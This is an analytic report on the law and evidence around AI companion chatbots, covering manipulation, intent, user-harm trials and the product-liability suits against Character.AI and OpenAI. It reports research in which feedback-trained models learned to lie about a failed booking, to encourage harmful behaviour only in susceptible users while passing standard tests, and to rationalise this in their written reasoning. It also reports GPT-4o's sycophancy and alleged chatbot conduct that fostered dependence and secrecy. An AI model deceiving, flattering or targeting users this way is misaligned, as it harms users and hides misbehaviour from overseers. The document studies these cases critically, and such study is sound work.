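Because the fines are so large, a court could still reject the Commission's reading and require purpose in the ordinary sense. There are two good arguments against this. The Act lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach among the factors that determine a fine, which implies that a breach can be negligent, though the list applies to the whole Act and not just to Article 5. Requiring human intent would also reward companies for not finding out what behavior their training had produced.

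### Intent in American law

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive. Deception depends on the likely effect on reasonable consumers, so a company that sincerely believes its advertisement can still break the law.

Product liability offers two main routes, and neither requires intent. A design defect claim depends on whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, which courts often judge by comparing it with a safer alternative. A negligence claim depends on whether the maker took reasonable care. An unplanned plea could fail both tests if the company could easily have removed it.

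A company's state of mind matters more to how much it pays than to whether it is liable. To win money for consumers after an administrative case over an unfair practice, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Kentucky's claim for $2,000 per violation covers only wilful violations. Juries can usually award punitive damages only for deliberate wrongdoing or conscious disregard of a danger, so an internal warning may help a plaintiff more than it helps the FTC.

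### How approval can turn into manipulation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that manipulation may come from a badly specified objective or from a design meant to keep users engaged, as well as from a developer's intention. Training on user feedback shows how this can happen:

1. Users read a reply and press thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. The company trains the model to produce more replies like the ones people approved of.
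3. The new version talks to users, who rate it again, and the cycle repeats.

This loop does not distinguish a reply that helped someone from one that only felt good at the time. It can also lead a model to treat some users differently from others. Suppose that 2% of users approve of encouragement to do something harmful and the rest dislike it. The following scores for three ways of replying use invented approval rates.

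| How the chatbot replies | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages harm with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages harm only with the 2% | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Training favours the last row if the model can tell the two groups apart. Overall approval rises by only 1.2 percentage points, so a manager looking at the average would see a slightly better product.

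Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether models would learn this. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging such behaviour.

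The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. With just 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

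The obvious precautions worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even at 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, scores on these tests matched those from before training.

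When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it is poor evidence of purpose. A company shouldn't be able to clear itself by showing that its chatbot's written reasoning expressed concern for the user.

These 2024 experiments involved no real users, and the simulated conversations, at one or two exchanges each, were too short to show that a model will learn to cultivate dependence over months. But they show that targeting can arise without anyone asking for it, which makes it harder for a company that trains on user approval to call the risk unforeseeable.

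Later work suggests that approval is not the only source of the problem, at least for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then imitates sample answers (instruction tuning), then learns from choices between pairs of answers (preference training). The table gives the models' average scores on a test of social sycophancy, such as validating users too readily when they ask for advice.

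| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Most of the sycophancy existed before preference training. Across this and two other tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' preference for flattery.

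This weakens companies' excuse that users asked for flattery through their ratings, because the developer chose the sample answers. But it also means a regulator can't assume engagement tuning made a companion sycophantic, since the model may already have been sycophantic when the company bought it.

But the study doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause. Other AI models that had been through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, so users' or raters' preferences may have entered through those answers. Yang and colleagues also didn't test training on live ratings, which OpenAI had tried in 2025.

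### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised everything, including one user's mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

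OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data, and had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

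The update went through several checks before release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the people who got the new model seemed to like it.
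- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

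*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people who tested a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

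OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the difference would matter a lot in court. A company that received a specific warning about sycophancy and released the model for its return rate has knowingly taken a risk, which is more serious than misjudging a vague comment about tone.

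The March version that OpenAI restored as the default had the same problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Several lawsuits now concern GPT-4o's effects on users.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act already applied when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, although authorities couldn't yet enforce it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the flattery, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But a system that learns flattery from user ratings resembles the European Commission's example of a system that learns manipulation from feedback. OpenAI would have struggled to show that its precautions suited the risk, since its competitor Anthropic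 had created a test for sycophancy in 2022. An authority would still have needed to prove that the flattery impaired a decision and caused significant harm, and the update lasted only a few days.

### What would prove purpose

A company's public statements are limited evidence that it intended to manipulate users. Replika's app store page, which Krook quotes, promised "an actual emotional connection". That shows an intention to create attachment, but most customers were presumably looking for it.

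The reward used in training is stronger evidence of intent, because it shows what the company selected for. A target for session length or daily visits proves that the company wanted engagement, but not that it wanted manipulation, since people also return to things that are useful. OpenAI explains its interest in return rates this way.

A/B tests can also show that a company chose a tactic for its effect. If a company compares a companion that pleads with users to stay with one that says goodnight, sees that the pleas keep people online and releases that version, it has chosen the pleas for their effect, whoever first wrote them. But if the new version combined several changes, the company may not know which of them worked. HH combined several changes, so its test shows that OpenAI chose a model that users liked better and returned to more often, but not that it chose flattery as the means.

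Ignored warnings are the best evidence of foresight if they concern the danger at issue. In 2020 OpenAI staff debated whether Replika should be allowed to use the company's technology, as it then did. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in May 2025 that even a year earlier it hadn't seen much use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But the 2020 debate was about another company's app, so it wasn't a warning about a particular update to ChatGPT.

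A company's response to a known problem is also relevant. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and released a less validating model that August. In October, however, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company was pushing to increase engagement when it knew about the risks, but that isn't evidence that anyone wanted users to become dependent.

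### Wanting engagement and wanting dependence

A company may aim for engagement, foresee that some users will become dependent, or aim to make them dependent. Krook illustrates the difference between aiming and foreseeing with Jeremy Bentham's hunter, who shoots at a deer knowing he is likely to hit the king. The hunter doesn't want to kill the king, but Bentham says he intends the death indirectly.

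One way to tell whether users' dependence was a company's goal or a side effect is to ask whether the company's plan would have failed without it. If users had stayed just as long without becoming dependent, a plan aimed only at engagement would still have worked, but a plan that relied on users feeling unable to leave would have failed.

| State of mind | Possible evidence | Under Article 5(1)(a) | In the United States |
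|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at engagement | Rewards for longer sessions | Not enough alone, but techniques that the reward selects may be purposeful | No intent needed; a case depends on injury or a misleading claim |
| Foresees dependence | Internal studies, staff warnings | Makes it harder to call manipulation incidental without precautions | Supports negligence, and punitive damages if the company disregards a serious danger |
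| Aims at dependence | A plan to make leaving painful | Strong evidence of a purposeful technique; significant harm still needed | Strongest case for penalties and punitive damages |

Most companion companies probably belong in one of the first two rows. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a "predictable consequence" of systems optimized for warmth and continued engagement, so companies shouldn't dismiss dependence as customer misuse. That is persuasive about attachment, but it is less clear that a company can predict how many attached users will come to serious harm. Both the exception for incidental manipulation and much of negligence law depend on whether it can.

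The maker of the invented app clearly aimed at engagement, because it tuned the app on session length, but the facts don't include what it foresaw. If the pleas emerged from training, the maker could have stopped rewarding them with a small change to the labelling software, so that messages sent after a user says goodbye didn't count. A maker that hadn't noticed the pleas could call them accidental, though it hadn't been very careful. If it had read a few transcripts and decided to leave the reward unchanged, the pleas would be its choice.

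## What studies show about harm to users

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion, so a survey showing that companion users are lonely doesn't show what caused their loneliness. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random. Several have followed people for weeks, although the larger ones tested general-purpose or specially adapted chatbots. None compared a commercial companion before and after its maker tuned it for longer sessions, which is the comparison a regulator would most like to see.

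### Trials lasting several weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Participants used text or one of two voices, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

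The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some effects of voice and topic, but the October revision found no significant effect of either. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version of the chatbot they had. The amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, though, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. Someone having a lonely month may have more time to talk to a chatbot. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

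*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing companion design. The researchers, mostly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, altered an open model's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences they couldn't have had. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional topics and others about politics.

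The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The last two rows are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect.

| Outcome | Difference with warm versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
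| Reliance on the AI (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD, not significant |

Warmth made people more attached but had no detectable effect on their health. The estimate for emotional health is fairly precise, so an average effect of more than about 0.05 SD in either direction is unlikely.

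Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, which people also found the most engaging, while the most effusive version put some of them off. A company that tuned only for appeal could therefore end up near the level of warmth that produces the most attachment without aiming for attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was only a little cooler than the moderately warm version. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation but only 4 points more after the twentieth, so ratings from single conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

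People who discussed their emotions finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, since they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the people who discussed politics were somewhat better off than that group. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to talk to the AI once or daily, so the comparison with the one-time group is only suggestive.

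Flattery from a chatbot had a small effect on how people felt about their social lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had no chatbot. Because it included a neutral chatbot, this study is a fairer test of flattery than Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which compared flattery with criticism.

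Participants who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem less satisfying by comparison.

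Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from 36 AI services, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and these participants also saw more people in person. Some had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The two-week group's general well-being didn't change detectably.

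The participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could distort the comparison, although the researchers' checks gave similar results. The trial provides little evidence about companions, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. If anything, it suggests that an assistant can displace human contact without acting like a friend. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not, which fits poorly with the claim that an extra 15 minutes a day causes the harm.

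### Dedicated companion apps

Trials of companion apps have been smaller. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The companion had no significant effect on their social health. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, so it would probably have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials.

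The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). De Freitas also led the research on how companions respond to goodbyes. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The relief was temporary and came largely from feeling heard. The experiments lasted a week at most, so they don't conflict with the month-long trials. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that people felt better after a conversation but were no healthier by the end of the month.

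Over a longer period, texting a human stranger may relieve loneliness more than texting a chatbot. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a preregistered study in which Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer. According to Metko, the study lasted two weeks, included a third group who kept a daily journal, and recruited from a population prone to loneliness. Texting the human reduced loneliness more. But the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the study may underrate what a commercial companion can do.

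The clearest lasting benefit comes from Flourish, a wellness app that tries to direct users back to other people and used no manipulative tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial among students, found that loneliness declined faster in the group who used Flourish than in the control group. The researchers suspect that much of the improvement came from the real-world actions the app encourages, such as expressing gratitude to someone. The result supports the argument that a safer design is feasible, but it doesn't justify a companion that uses emotional appeals to keep users from leaving.

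### Do companions make people lonely?

Longer studies have mostly observed people's own choices. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt less socially connected later increased their use of chatbots for company, which is direct evidence that loneliness affects who uses them. Greater use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not a decline on a broader, more stable measure of social connection.

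In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn emphasises that turning to AI for companionship may make loneliness worse. The evidence for that half of the cycle is weaker because it depends on the measure used. The paper describes the analyses as exploratory, and PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

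*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of a dedicated platform. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The link between chatbot use and well-being through in-person contact was very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

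The researchers take this as a sign that companions displace human contact. But they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A user may see her friends less because of her companion, or talk to the companion because her friends have moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and nobody knows whether they were doing better or worse.

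*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by the same group, suggests which users may be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. These are also the people most likely to have had low well-being before they downloaded the app.

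Other surveys are more favourable. In one, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. That would be an important benefit for a regulator to weigh when considering a ban on all companions, but the figure relies on users' own accounts of what would have happened otherwise. A separate study reported that Replika relieved loneliness, though PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* notes that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected.

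Lonely people may even benefit more from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey in Guangzhou. Older adults who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, the more dependent were lonelier. Neither finding establishes cause, but they suggest that using a companion differs from depending on one, and that a study measuring only hours of use can't distinguish the two.

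Surveys of current users can also make companions look better than they are, because people who found an app upsetting may have deleted it. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using the platform.

### Minors

The law protects children more than adults, but the evidence about them is weaker. None of the longer trials above set out to study under-18s, and most of the evidence on them comes from surveys and short experiments. The experiment that Zarkos cites, for example, measured adolescents' immediate impressions of a chatbot's replies, not the effects of using one for months.

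PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes a study of students who seemed to use chatbots to cope rather than as real friends. Those who often used them socially weren't necessarily lonelier. PsyPost describes this as a finding about loneliness "over time", but the study was cross-sectional, so it observed students at only one point and couldn't track change.

Results from adults may not apply to a 13-year-old, who may get attached more easily and has had less practice at friendship. Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning a child to a companion they suspect is harmful. They could instead pay willing teenagers to stop using one, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 also made it possible to compare users just under 18, who lost their companions, with those just over 18, who kept them. The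 company's records could support such a study if someone had also measured how both groups were coping.

### How researchers measure dependence

Questionnaires about emotional dependence mostly measure distress, not whether the companion displaces other parts of life. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and also measured how much they relied on the AI, confided in it and felt understood by it. Fang and colleagues scored emotional dependence separately from problematic use. The Guangzhou researchers used their own index, which they say needs further validation. A user who counts as dependent in one study might therefore not count as dependent in another.

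Kirk and colleagues also ran a behavioural test at the end of the month. Participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye reported much more sadness at parting, so the test probably measures some attachment. It also measures politeness, since many participants in the farewell experiments were polite to a chatbot they had used for only 15 minutes.

In Kirk's trial, about 23% of participants fitted a "dependency" profile, meaning that they became sadder when conversations ended while liking the AI less. The idea comes from research on addiction, in which people may keep wanting something they no longer enjoy. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the AI rather than a cold one, one more person fitted the profile. When warmth was combined with emotional conversations, there was one more for every 11 people.

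This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the reported odds imply that about a fifth of those using the cold versions also fitted the profile. It is hard to believe that so many adults became addicted to a cold chatbot in a month of ten-minute conversations. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people knew the study was ending. The profile may identify an early stage of something serious, but nobody has shown that people who fit it go on to lose sleep, jobs or friends.

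A clinician would look for that kind of impairment. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires loss of control over gaming and significant impairment in areas such as family life, education or work, normally for at least a year. Researchers studying companions have used recognised questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness, but these screen for symptoms and don't establish that the companion caused them. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes one study in which people classed as dependent on chatbots were more depressed and anxious, though the link varied with what they used the chatbot for. In Kirk's trial, warmth increased attachment without affecting emotional health, so an attachment score can't be used in place of a clinical measure.

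### What the evidence could prove in a case

The trials don't show that a companion's design is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to ordinary adults, or substantial injury under Section 5. The clearest unfavourable effects are between 0.1 and 0.2 SD. A change of 0.1 SD would move a person of median loneliness to about the 54th percentile. The European Commission wants effects on individuals to be material and significant, and the FTC ordinarily discounts emotional effects, so a shift of that size is unlikely to be enough for either. Loneliness fell within two weeks when people gave up AI, which suggests that some of the effect is reversible.

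Companies can't treat these results as proof of safety, however. If one user in 1,000 became severely worse, by two standard deviations, and everyone else stayed the same, the average would change by 0.002 SD, far too little for Kirk's trial to detect. A trial of 2,028 people would include about two such cases. The researchers also monitored participants' welfare throughout, which a commercial app may not do. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes dependence and displacement as documented in some subgroups but not yet measured as causal effects across the population.

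What a regulator could prove therefore depends on the group it wants to protect.

| Users | Best evidence | Likely use in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | Trials lasting two to four weeks | Shows that warmth causes attachment, but not serious harm |
| Adults with few human contacts | Year-long and one-off surveys | Makes a risk plausible; weak on causation |
| People in crisis | Individual cases and company records | May show that serious harm was foreseeable, but not how often the design causes it |
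| Minors | Surveys and short experiments | Supports precaution; a case still needs evidence of serious harm |

Neither test requires a randomised trial. An authority could combine weaker studies with internal warnings, complaints and expert opinion, and conclude that serious harm was likely among people the company knew to be isolated or unwell. The case would be much stronger if the company's data showed that those users got worse after a particular change to the product.

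The answer would also be different if dependence counted as a significant harm, which the Commission's guidelines leave open. One extra case of dependence for every 23 users would mean about 43,000 cases among the hypothetical app's million users, compared with 1,000 users who seriously deteriorate. An authority that relied on the 43,000 figure would have to persuade a court that growing sadder over a month when chats end is serious psychological damage, and the current scales don't support that.

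Companies are better placed than universities to find rare harms. The maker of the invented app has a million users, which is enough to detect a doubling of serious deterioration if it can reliably identify who has become ill. So far, it has measured only how long users stay.

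## What the product-liability suits have decided

A court in a product-liability suit has to decide what one product did to one person, while population studies measure a chatbot's average effect. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and the maker of Character.AI over suicides and delusions, and some allege that the companies built their chatbots to create emotional dependence. The main rulings so far came before trial, when a judge decides only whether a claim can go ahead. The closest jury verdicts are in social media cases.

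### What the families have to prove

The suits usually combine four claims. Most of the law is state law, so the details vary.

| Claim | What the family must show | What must have caused the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous | The defective feature, not just the product |
| Failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about | The missing warning, because a proper one would have changed what someone did |
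| Negligence | The maker owed a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care | The careless act or omission |
| Wrongful death | One of the faults above | That fault must have caused the death |

Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, which often depends on whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. California allows either test. Under its risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

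The risk-benefit test probably suits a claim about emotional appeals better than the consumer-expectations test does. People have no settled expectations about how dangerous an AI companion should be, but it is easy to describe a safer design, such as one that says goodnight without an emotional appeal.

Causation requires that the fault actually contributed to the injury and that the injury was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Many courts ask whether the fault was a "substantial factor" in the injury, so it needn't be the only cause.

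Suicide makes the second part much harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. One exception covers defendants with a duty to protect the person, such as hospitals and jails. Another applies if the wrong caused a mental state in which the person couldn't control a suicidal impulse. A California appeals court accepted this exception in *Tate v. Canonica* in 1960.

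The second exception gives families a legal reason to allege dependence or delusion. If a chatbot merely failed to talk a user out of suicide, its maker can compare it to the church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*. In that 1988 case, the California Supreme Court held that the counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help. The comparison is weaker if the chatbot made the user ill or turned the user against people who could have helped.

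Foreseeability is also a problem for plaintiffs. In 1990 a federal appeals court rejected a mother's claim that her son's absorption in Dungeons & Dragons had led to his suicide, because the publisher had no reason to expect it. A chatbot company may have more reason to expect harm, because its servers process every message, while a game publisher can't hear what players say at the table.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

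Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order issued on 21 May by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the fullest public account of her allegations. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and no court has tested them.

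Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, though another character claimed to be a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were sexual. The character Daenerys Targaryen asked him to stay faithful to her and not to entertain other women's interest. The complaint alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with her.

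He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and began paying for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he was coming home to her. The chatbot replied that he should come as soon as possible. He killed himself moments later.

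Both sides could have used these facts. His attachment was intense, and the last exchange came just before his death. But the chatbot's final messages, as quoted in the order, don't mention death, and the defence could have argued that the software was continuing a love story. His diagnosis wouldn't have proved that he was already ill when he started using the app, because he received it afterwards.

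Garcia blamed the product's human-like design as well as its missing safeguards. Characters stuttered, appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were real people. Testifying to a Senate committee in September 2025, Garcia (2025) also criticised a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". According to Tech Policy Press, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices.

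#### What the judge decided

The judge let most of the case go ahead. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary by internet-law scholar Goldman, includes several of the holdings below.

| Question | Ruling in May 2025 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it | Where a companion's manner of speaking belongs |
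| Is its output protected speech? | The judge was not prepared to say so "at this stage" | Whether it is speech, and whether that would defeat the claims |
| Can the company rely on its users' right to receive speech? | Yes | Whether that right applies to this output |
| Did the defendants owe a duty of care? | Garcia alleged enough, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk | Whether they were careless and caused the death |
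| Did they fail to warn? | Garcia alleged enough, because she said a warning would have led her to stop her son using the app | Whether that is true |
| Is Google responsible? | Garcia alleged enough, both as a supplier of a component and for aiding and abetting | What Google supplied and what it knew |
| Did they intentionally inflict emotional distress? | No; the judge dismissed this claim | Nothing further at this stage |

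The judge did not find that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and she did not hold that chatbot output lacks constitutional protection. Her list of the defendants' main arguments didn't include Section 230, so the ruling doesn't help settle whether that law covers chatbots.

The judge's distinction between the app and its expressions is easy to apply to a missing age check, which anyone can identify without reading a conversation. It is much harder to apply to companion design, because much of a companion's human-like nature consists of words. In discussing Google's liability, the judge accepted that the model's human-like nature could be the defect that led Sewell to read too much into its replies.

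Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because one can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument seems too strong when the alleged defect is a missing parental control, but persuasive when it is a chatbot's plea for the user to stay online. He also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. This argument lost some force in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

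On the speech question, the defendants compared the chatbot with video-game characters and social media. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida replied that what mattered was how the chatbot resembled them, and that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because stringing words together is what speech means. He thinks the only sensible question for a court is who the speaker is. FIRE asked for an immediate appeal. Defendants in federal court can't automatically appeal after losing a motion to dismiss, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The case settled before any appeals court ruled on the speech question.

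Engagement tuning came up mainly in the claim for unjust enrichment. Garcia alleged that the company used her son's data to hold his attention and so collect more data for its models. The judge also let this claim proceed, without deciding whether such use was improper. Goldman objects that nearly every business uses customer data to keep customers coming back, which would make the theory very broad.

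#### The settlement

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The agreements were "in principle", and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies didn't publish the terms.

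A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid legal costs, publicity or handing over documents. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether Garcia would have won.

### The suits against OpenAI and Google

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued in August. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, told him to keep his plans from his family and helped him prepare. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

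The flags are probably the family's best evidence, because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger and the conversation still continued. The 1,275 mentions of suicide are harder to interpret, since some may have been warnings. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April. That fits the claim that ChatGPT drew him in, but he might also have used it more because his condition was worsening for other reasons.

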